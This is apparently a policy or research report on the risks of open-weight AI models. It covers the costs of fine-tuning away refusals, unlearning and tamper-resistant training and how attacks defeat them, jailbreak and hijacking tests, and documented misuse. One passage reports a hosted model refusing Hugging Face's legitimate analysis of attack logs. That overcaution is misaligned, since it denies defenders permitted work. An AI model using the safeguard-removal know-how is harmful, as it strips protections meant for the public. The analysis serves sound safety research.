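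OpenAI knowingly gave up these options when it released gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that a determined attacker could fine-tune the models for harm and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. It also says businesses may need to build their own versions of the safeguards around OpenAI's hosted models. Before release, OpenAI tested versions deliberately fine-tuned for harm and judged that they fell short of its threshold for high risk.

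OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face has shown 3,626,226 downloads in one month, along with 62 fine-tuned versions and 54 quantised ones. The number of users could be much smaller or larger than the download count, but this hardly matters for a recall, because one surviving copy is enough to make more. The file is about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single data-centre chip. Casper and colleagues contrast this release with the GPT-4o rollback to compare what OpenAI could do about a fault in each model. They don't report a fault in gpt-oss-120b that called for a recall.

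### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A company can't close a model once it has opened it, so hosting the model first preserves the choice of whether to open it later. That choice has what economists call option value if the company expects to learn something about the model in the meantime.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a hazard that does 1 unit of harm for each month it lasts. If the company hosts the model, it fixes the hazard in one month, but if it has published the weights, the hazard lasts 24 months, by which time most people have moved to newer models.

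expected loss = chance of hazard × harm per month × months until it ends

Hosted: 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1

Open: 0.1 × 1 × 24 = 2.4

The open release has an expected loss 2.3 units higher. The company has to weigh this against what people lose while they wait for the weights. Toh and Jain, who oppose open release for the most capable models, list private use, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent audits and less dependence on a few providers among its benefits. Suppose the company hosts the model for three months, fixes any hazard it finds, and then publishes the weights. If those months are certain to reveal the hazard, waiting is better as long as openness is worth less than about 0.77 units a month (2.3 divided by 3).

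But suppose three months of hosting has only a one-half chance of revealing the hazard, and a hazard that nobody notices still ends 24 months after the model first appeared. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 24) = 1.25 units. Waiting reduces the expected loss by only 1.15 units, so it is worthwhile only if openness is worth less than about 0.38 units a month. A company that doesn't look for problems while it waits gains almost nothing from the delay.

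The result depends most on the difference between 1 month and 24, and the 24 is a guess. It also depends on who uses the model. If 80% of an open model's use runs through hosts and businesses that install a correction within a month, the expected loss falls from 2.4 to 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 24) = 0.56. An 80% share is plausible for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which many users would be glad to lose. It is much less plausible for help with cyberattacks, because attackers keep the old copy.

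The harm per month should include only harm that the release adds. If other models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic found with the Amazon technique, the added harm is close to zero and waiting achieves little. The example also assumes that harm is spread evenly over time. If the hazard were instead a single attack in the first month that caused 24 units of harm, the expected harm would be 2.4 units for both kinds of release, since the host's fix would come too late.

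The example also assumes that a host finds problems quickly. If the host overlooks a hazard for a year, the expected loss is 1.2 units, half as much as in the open case. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one, so they might find the hazard earlier. This would help the developer with its next model and any user willing to update, but it wouldn't fix an attacker's copy.

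### How hosting fails

People misuse hosted models too. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of harmful uses. An attacker can get past a ban or an identity check with a stolen account, and someone refused by one company can try a competitor. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the company's own fine-tuning service, but they argue that a host can detect such an attack and cut off the customer. This is an advantage over open weights only if the host monitors use closely enough to notice the attack.

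Hosted models can also leak capabilities permanently. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek distil its models by querying them on a large scale. Closing the accounts afterwards doesn't remove what the laboratories' own models have learned. Distillation probably gives a rival less than the weights would, so hosting still offers some protection, but the distinction between closed and open models is less sharp than the worked example implies.

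The power to switch a model off is a danger to the people who rely on it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and nearly all of them had nothing to do with the Amazon report. Rozenshtein calls the effect of the order a "global kill switch" and objects that no law sets standards for using it. Some observers suspected a political motive because the government was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece by a supporter of AI oversight, argues that this shutdown did nothing for safety and raises the question of who should be able to use such a switch and on what evidence.

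Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the episode taught foreign governments and businesses that relying on American AI is risky. They treat Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the next day as a response to the directive. Z.ai released the model under a permissive licence and advertised that customers anywhere could download it and run it themselves. It can't have trained the model overnight, so at most it chose the timing and marketing in response. The lasting loss of trust they predict is also hard to judge from an article published on the day Fable 5 came back.

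Still, an order like the one of 12 June would not have taken GLM-5.2 away from a customer who had already downloaded it. Someone using it through a host would also have had some protection, because they could have switched to another host. A hospital that can't tolerate an interruption could keep an open-weight model as a backup. The backup would probably be weaker than the hosted model, and the hospital would need to run its own filters and monitoring.

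## Safeguards built into the weights

People who download a model get only the protections that its developer trained into the weights. Most developers of chat models train them to decline harmful requests, but this training is easy to add and undo. A few also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or to remove it before release. Keeping it out from the start protects for longer than refusals or later removal, though the good evidence for this comes from biology.

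### Declining to answer and not knowing the answer

Suppose two models receive a request for help with growing a dangerous virus. One refuses. The other gives a vague and partly wrong answer because its training data contained almost nothing on the subject. Neither response is useful to someone typing into a chat window. But someone who can fine-tune the models only has to train the first to stop refusing, whereas they have to teach the second the virology, using texts they must find and choose themselves.

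Late in training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. By then the model has learned from trillions of tokens of text. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training leaves this knowledge in place and affects when the model uses it. This training makes a fairly small change to the weights, so another small change can reverse it.

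### What it costs to undo refusals

Some of the clearest recent figures on removing safeguards concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe tests at Anthropic in which they removed the model's refusals, and Vonk (2026) summarises the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. The work took about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200. GLM-5.3 had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered version refused between 2% and 12%. Its performance on science questions did not drop, which fits the idea that refusals are separate from a model's knowledge and can be removed on their own. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

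An attacker may not need to alter the weights. Fasano and colleagues tried three simple techniques on GLM-5.3 in a simulated world, and the model complied with the harmful task in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. Ordinary prompting produced the 64% rate but failed on Claude. The other two techniques require more control over the model than Anthropic gives its customers.

Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that the findings suit its business. But anyone with a few thousand dollars can check them, because the weights are public.

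Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety work. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that the company described several protections, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is built into the weights, so Z.ai's description fits its own service much better than a downloaded copy.

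People also weaken refusals without meaning to. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on common, harmless datasets can erode its safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) by fine-tuning two chat models on a popular set of everyday instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that drew a seriously harmful answer rose from about 5% to about 32% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. This probably happens because the examples in such a dataset all reward helpful answers, never refusals.

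A hospital that fine-tunes a model on radiology reports could unintentionally make it refuse less. The hospital can check for this by repeating the refusal tests after fine-tuning, and it can mix examples of refusals into its training data. Accidental weakening is an easier problem than deliberate removal because the hospital wants the safeguard to work.

### How GLM-5.2 refuses as shipped

Many people never modify the model they download, so its refusals still matter. In mid-2026, two organisations tested the refusals of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and got results that look contradictory.

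The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced models, ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model's capabilities and refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI also tested the model, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* repeats SaferAI's results from a TechCrunch report.

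| Tester | Requests | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 30 single cyber requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | 10 agentic tasks of developing an exploit | Refused none |
| CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models |
| SaferAI | Offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |

The wording of the requests explains most of the difference. CAISI gave each of its 30 cyber requests a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks are legitimate in other settings. Refusal training teaches a model to react to such signs. CAISI's exploit tasks had no such framing. The model received a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with a known flaw, and was told to build the most powerful exploit it could, as security researchers do in their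 work. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 messages for each task and never objected. SaferAI's tasks seem to have been closer to these exploit tasks than to CAISI's openly malicious requests.

The two evaluations agree where they overlap. GLM-5.2 refuses to help people who state a bad purpose, but helps them if they leave it out. This gives some protection against impulsive or careless users, but very little against someone who has thought about how to ask.

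CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on GLM-5.2 and used whichever worked best. The model still refused most of the malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because it left the trained-in refusals intact.

A model that complies with a harmful request may still fail at the task. On the full set of 41 V8 flaws, GLM-5.2 earned about 21% of the available marks, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. CAISI's biology test measured how often the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the details were right. A fluent but wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure even though it might not help anybody.

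CAISI tested the refusals of Claude and GPT-5.5 with their operators' filters switched on, as the public would use them, and tested GLM-5.2 with no added filters, as someone would run it at home. This is the right comparison for judging what a member of the public can get from each model, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI trains better refusals into the weights than Z.ai does. It is similarly unclear how much the weights account for the refusals of Claude Opus 4.7, which were so consistent that SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark.

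GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded, although GLM-5.2 was less resistant than the American models to attacks that software had tailored to it. This protection is also in the weights, so anyone could train it away, but the person running the model has good reason to keep it because it protects them.

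### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid relying on refusals by removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining. The leading test of this idea for open-weight models is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts on biology relevant to weapons. Because the models were otherwise alike, they could attribute differences between them to the filter.

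The filter worked in stages. It first searched every document for terms that suggested a hazardous topic. In some versions, a slower classifier then assessed the flagged documents to determine which to discard, so it ran on only a small part of the data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model. The share should be smaller still for larger models, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, whereas that needed for training also grows with the number of parameters.

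Filtering took computing power and also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in the models' unrelated abilities, but a developer of a scientific model might want some of the discarded texts. Mistakes are also slow to correct, because a developer may not discover that a filter let too much through until the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

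O'Brien and colleagues tested durability by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes this as more than ten times as effective as defences that developers add after training.

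It helps to convert the 300 million tokens into computing time, using the rule of thumb for training:

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^6) = 1.2 × 10^19 operations

One H100 would finish this tampering in about nine hours, for less than $20 at the hourly price Anthropic paid. So the defence doesn't make tampering expensive in chip time, at least for a model this small. But an attacker also needs a large body of the right text, which takes knowledge to assemble. That would be hard for a novice but not for a state weapons programme that already had the documents, though such a programme would also have less need of the model.

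O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had fetched it. The models could read, reason and follow ordinary biology, so they could use a missing fact once someone supplied it. This weakness is more serious than it would have been a few years ago because most models now work with search tools. Filtering still leaves the person to find a correct source, and the model has less background knowledge to help it notice errors in that source.

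O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it handles a dangerous topic. This helped when an attacker supplied dangerous information in the prompt, but an attacker who also fine-tuned the model defeated every combination of defences tested.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found this filtering ineffective when they fine-tuned the model as a determined attacker might.

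There are several possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI's filter may have let more harmful text through. Gpt-oss-120b is also about seventeen times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A strong model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless texts. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the question, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

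*Deep Ignorance* therefore shows that filtering can work in a small model, but not that it will work in a model people would choose for advanced biology. The study also measured knowledge mainly with written test questions, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that being able to answer such questions does not mean being able to grow a virus. Most of the praise for the method comes from people close to it, since O'Brien is one of Casper's co-authors and the UK AI Security Institute took part in the research. But the institute cites separate work at Anthropic, which also found that filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones.

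Filtering works much better on knowledge than on behaviour. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing a whole field of science or engineering can produce a lasting safeguard, whereas removing toxic language or examples of compliance with harmful requests does not. A model can pick up a rude tone from very few examples, but it can't learn the many facts of a science that way. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering works poorly on very narrow scientific topics, perhaps because a model can infer the few missing facts from related material.

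### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who already has a finished model. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from such a model by further training. Most of them balance two aims:

training loss = remaining knowledge of hazardous text + α × damage to ordinary abilities

Training reduces this total, in which α sets the weight given to keeping the model useful. If α is too low, the model loses much of its knowledge of ordinary biology along with the hazardous knowledge. If α is too high, the model changes little.

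*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a well-known unlearning method, along with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The method scrambles the model's internal signals on hazardous text and holds them steady on other text. In a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions fell from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one percentage point.

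By those scores, the model had lost almost all of its dangerous knowledge and little else. But a multiple-choice test can't distinguish a model that has lost a fact from one that can no longer produce it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that can. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that couldn't be guessed from one another, so if the model recovered facts it hadn't been retrained on, those facts must still have been in the weights. With the unlearning methods they tried, the model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on those facts.

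This suggests that the unlearning methods available in 2024 worked more like a deep form of refusal than like removal of knowledge. It also explains why filtering does so much better, since a filtered model has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to recover.

Tamper-resistant training tackles fine-tuning directly. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed a leading method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. At each round, the training software makes a copy of the model and attacks it by fine-tuning it for harm. It measures how far the safeguard has failed in the attacked copy, and then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less:

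training loss = loss on ordinary tasks + λ × failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack

This objective measures how the model would behave after someone had tampered with it, whereas ordinary safety training considers only its current behavior. The parameter λ sets how much weight the behavior after tampering gets. The developer repeats the process with many different simulated attacks, which takes far more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. The model also lost some of its general ability.

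Researchers measure how durable such a defence is by fine-tuning the protected model for a fixed number of steps on a fixed number of examples, and recording how its score on the hazardous questions changes. A good defence keeps the score near chance for many steps. The result is only as informative as the strongest attack tested, because a real attacker can choose a different one. Testers therefore need to vary the data, the learning rate and the share of the weights they train.

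Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the original tests, even different random choices during fine-tuning, could make the protection fail. The original researchers had trained against some attacks and tested against rather similar ones, so their results gave little evidence of protection against attacks they had not anticipated.

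Later work reached similar conclusions. Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. According to the UK AI Security Institute's overview, a few dozen training examples can undo existing tamper-resistant methods within minutes.

Some of these results are now two years old, and better methods may follow. But Casper and colleagues think that developers can at best make tampering burdensome, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A useful target would be to make tampering take about as much work as teaching the same skill to a model that never had it, since beyond that point an attacker would do better to start from another model. Filtering comes closest to that target, and the methods that developers apply after pretraining have so far fallen well short of it.

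### Why cyber is harder to filter than biology

Filtering suits a subject when the dangerous part is small, specialised and easy to separate from what ordinary users need, as it is in some areas of biology. Few people need a general-purpose model to explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible, and much of the relevant knowledge consists of particular facts and methods in a limited technical literature. A model without that knowledge can still explain vaccination, help a student with cell biology or summarise a patient's notes. It is less useful to researchers who work on dangerous viruses, but a developer could host an unfiltered version for them and check who they are.

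Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. To fix a flaw, a programmer has to find it, understand how it works and often show that someone could exploit it. An attacker does the same things. The main differences are who owns the computer and what the person does next, neither of which appears in the code.

The ability to carry out cyberattacks depends less on specific facts than dangerous work in biology does. A model that learns to program well learns how memory, networks and browsers behave, and can combine this knowledge into an attack that no document in its training data described. An agent can then run the attack, read the error message and try again, whereas a biology experiment needs somebody in a laboratory.

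Developers can still remove the material most openly meant for attacks from a model's training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection removed collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance for attackers from Beam's training data, and trained the model to refuse cyber misuse. These measures probably make Beam less able to produce ready-made attacks, but they can't remove its general skill at finding bugs without making it worse at programming, which is a main reason people download such models. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

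Refusals can also block legitimate defensive work. In 2026, an autonomous agent that OpenAI was testing broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercial hosted model, but the model refused on safety grounds, according to *when guardrails go wrong*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the logs and stolen credentials didn't have to go to another company. GLM-5.2's readiness to comply counted against it in SaferAI's tests but made it useful to Hugging Face in this case.

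Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. In the Hugging Face incident, an expert team used an open model well during an emergency. This only partly supports Delangue, because most hospitals have no such team.

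## Observed misuse of openly released models

The best evidence that people misuse openly released models concerns image generators. Offenders have adapted these models to make sexual images of children and of women who did not consent. Researchers have counted thousands of copies of language models without safeguards but have documented far fewer harmful acts committed with them.

### Synthetic images of child sexual abuse

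The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. According to its *Harm without limits* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw that year.

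How fast AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery appears to be growing depends on what is counted. The number of files rose by 14%, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The number of reports containing such files rose from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos rose by more than 26,000%. If the file counts are comparable, the main change was a shift to video, since nearly all of the roughly 7,000 files in 2024 were still images, and there were only about 4,600 still images in 2025.

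The IWF's count is strong evidence that the material exists but a poor estimate of how much there is, because the IWF can count only what reaches it. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the files came from user reports, and that analysts label a file as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or a victim identifies it as fake. As generators improve, fewer files will contain visible mistakes, and analysts may mistake more of them for photographs. The IWF also can't see material that people keep offline or share over encrypted networks.

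The evidence that offenders prefer open models is also good, though less direct. IWF analysts who read offenders' forums call open-source models the "tool of choice". Offenders warn each other against hosted services because the operators could keep records and trace them, and some forums ban members who try such services. In December 2025 the analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, including some that reproduce the faces of identified victims. Elsewhere they found free models that offenders had trained on pictures of a woman in her twenties whose abuser had filmed her as a child.

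The share of the 8,029 files that came from open models is much harder to determine, because people can remove the data that would identify the generator. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making this material, but they rely partly on earlier IWF work, so their account isn't fully independent confirmation.

### Deepfake variants of image models

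A deepfake is a realistic synthetic picture of an identifiable person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models that people make to produce deepfakes. They first collected data on every model tagged "Celebrity" on a popular website for sharing image models. Between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024, uploaders published 34,439 of these models, and people downloaded them 14.9 million times.

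Hawkins and colleagues took 15,349 variants of two popular families of open image models from that site and Hugging Face, and labelled each by hand using its name and description. Just over 2,000 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Deepfake variants made up about 18% of the sample from the image site but only 4% of the one from Hugging Face. The 18% may overstate the share for the whole site, because the sample there left out little-used variants and covered only the small add-on files produced by low-rank adaptation, the method people use to make most deepfake variants.

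This is strong evidence that people publish and download such models in large numbers, but weaker evidence of how they use them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants as "sexy" and well under 1% as nude or explicit, but the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to omit those tags. Some users may only have wanted harmless pictures of a film star. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent in any description they examined. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

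Nobody can count the images that people made, because one download might lead to thousands of images or none, and the images stay on the user's computer unless the user shares them. Hawkins and colleagues made no images themselves, for ethical reasons.

Uploads of "Celebrity" variants jumped in August 2024, the month a new family of open image models came out. By December, deepfakes made up 44% of that family's add-on files on the site. The timing suggests the release made deepfakes better or easier to produce, though without it some of the same people might have kept using older models.

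The image site seems to have enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children much better than its rules on adults. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants for making such pictures, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse material. The IWF found such models on the dark web instead. A survey of public websites can miss the worst variants because the sites have removed them.

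### Counting language models without safeguards

People also publish language models from which they have removed the refusals. This takes little compute because refusal training changes the weights so little. They usually label these models "uncensored", which makes them easy to search for. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number on Hugging Face at about 7,000 in November 2025. The newest count is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Other counts are in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), and a May 2026 NPR news story, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

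| Source | Period | Method | Number on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To about March 2025 | Traced links between models and datasets | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Keyword search, then filtering | 8,608 |
| Casper | November 2025 | Simple keyword search | About 7,000 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models altered by one particular method | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 |
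| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Keyword search, then sorting by a language model | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

These totals differ mostly because the studies used different definitions. Lin and colleagues included compressed copies, which made up about three quarters of their total, and base models that never had safeguards to remove. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which can pick up models built for writing fiction. 10a Labs separated originals from copies and found an average of 2.4 copies per original, so a count of files can be more than three times the number of models that someone altered.

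Both counts that cover a long period show rapid growth. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 new originals a month until a program that automates the removal came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. NPR's count has risen tenfold since 2024, although it covers only one method.

The label is usually accurate. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models, which complied with 80% of them on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap, with compliance rates of 69% for modified models and 23% for unmodified ones. Neither test established whether the answers would have helped someone cause harm.

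Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the whole set of 8,608 models, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. As with other models, downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Lin and colleagues found 25 models with more than a million downloads each, but the most popular, with almost 20 million, was a general-purpose base model from Mistral that most people presumably wanted for ordinary work.

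### Criminal and state use

The best-documented use of an open-weight language model by a state-linked group was in a July 2025 attack on Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's national computer emergency team, reports that officials received an email that appeared to come from a ministry and had malware in its attachment. The malware sent written descriptions of tasks to a language model, which turned them into computer commands. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, the model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

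The evidence that the malware used this model is strong, because investigators had the program itself. However, The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) reports that CERT-UA had only medium confidence in attributing the attack to APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the malware of that name as the first known to use a language model directly in its attacks. The malware generated commands by querying a model hosted on Hugging Face, not one the attackers ran privately, so the case doesn't demonstrate the loss of control that comes with a downloaded copy. An attacker could have written similar commands in advance, but researchers at IBM suggested that generating them during the attack may make the malware harder to detect.

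There is moderately good evidence that commercial services use uncensored models. Lin and colleagues checked websites' settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, and identified 52 that used such models. Sexual role-play was offered by 37 and help with hacking or malicious code by 10, and some offered both. Lin and colleagues treat all 52 as malicious, which seems too broad, since sexual role-play between an adult and a chatbot is legal in many places. However, they report that some of the role-play involved children. They also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums.

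Sellers' descriptions of their tools are weak evidence that open models are being misused. The seller of one underground toolkit advertised it as a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages, but Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's hosted model Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, which covers the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Criminals may advertise self-hosting because their customers want privacy.

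10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software built on uncensored models and found 1,643 projects. A language model classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, and no human checked its accuracy. The malicious category is broad, covering hacking and fraud as well as content that exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. GitHub users star projects they like or want to find again, and these projects averaged about seven stars each, which suggests that most had few users. Published code of this kind shows that somebody wanted to build a harmful tool, but not that anyone used it in an attack.

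*Silent Brothers*, by the security research group SentinelLABS, offers a rare look at self-hosted models. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 computers in 130 countries whose owners had left a locally run model open to the internet. On at least 201 of them, or about 0.1%, the model had standing instructions to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read only some models' instructions and wasn't designed to identify models with altered weights. Criminals who are careful about privacy are also unlikely to leave a machine exposed.

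SentinelLABS warns that strangers could use these exposed machines to produce spam or phishing messages while the owners pay for the electricity. This would make misuse even harder to trace, because the requests would lead back to the owners, who had nothing to do with it.

The weakest evidence is what people say about themselves. NPR cites a report from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, about a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model. NPR also describes a cybercrime forum where one user wanted help with scam calls and another recommended a program for removing safeguards. These conversations don't show that anyone committed a crime, though either may have led to one.

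These models also have legitimate uses. NPR's interviewees mention cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible terrorist attacks. The developer of one program for removing refusals told NPR that a few large companies shouldn't decide what everyone may ask. That argument could be right even if some people use the program for crime.

### Why known cases are a poor guide

The number of known cases depends on how much misuse there is and how easily other people can discover it:

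known cases = actual cases × chance that a case comes to light

Companies that host models employ people to look for abuse in their own records. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on investigations of break-ins, Google's own research and what Google learns from Gemini. Google has no such records for models that attackers run on their own machines.

Counts of known cases alone don't show whether misuse is more common with hosted models or with private copies of open ones, because one kind may be more likely to be discovered. Suppose investigators know of 100 cases involving hosted models and 5 involving private copies. If both kinds are equally likely to be discovered, misuse of hosted models is 20 times as common. But if a hosted case is 20 times as likely to be discovered, the actual numbers are equal.

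Similarly, an absence of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed the misuse if it were happening. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain kind of misuse is happening, and a year passes without a known case. If that misuse would have had a 90% chance of being discovered, the estimate should fall to about 9%. If it would have had only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 49%.

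A large biological attack would be hard to miss, but investigators might never learn whether a model had helped. Victims of fraud who receive a convincing email usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. If someone asks a model they run privately about explosives and then loses interest, there may be no evidence to find.

None of this is evidence that hidden misuse is common. Running a model on a private machine hides legitimate work, such as a hospital's processing of patient notes, along with crime, and most people who run models at home have ordinary reasons for wanting privacy. To estimate how much misuse is hidden, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on a host's records, such as computers seized by police, surveys of victims, or malware recovered after an attack.

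This is also partly why the record is strongest for image models. An abusive picture can circulate for years, and analysts or the victim may recognise the person in it, whereas a language model's answer is usually seen only by the person who asked for it.

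## Measuring the risk a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. Even a complete record of misuse would not be enough to measure it, because some offenders would have used a hosted model, a search engine or older software if they could not have downloaded a model. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, called marginal risk the critical question about open models and proposed comparing them with closed models and older technologies. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus on judging openness by marginal risk. The report's definition covers decreases in risk as well as increases, so a release that helps defenders more than attackers has a negative marginal risk.

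### Six steps

The best-known method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They based it on threat modelling, which computer-security teams use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst goes through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
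2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, including by using the models themselves.
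6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

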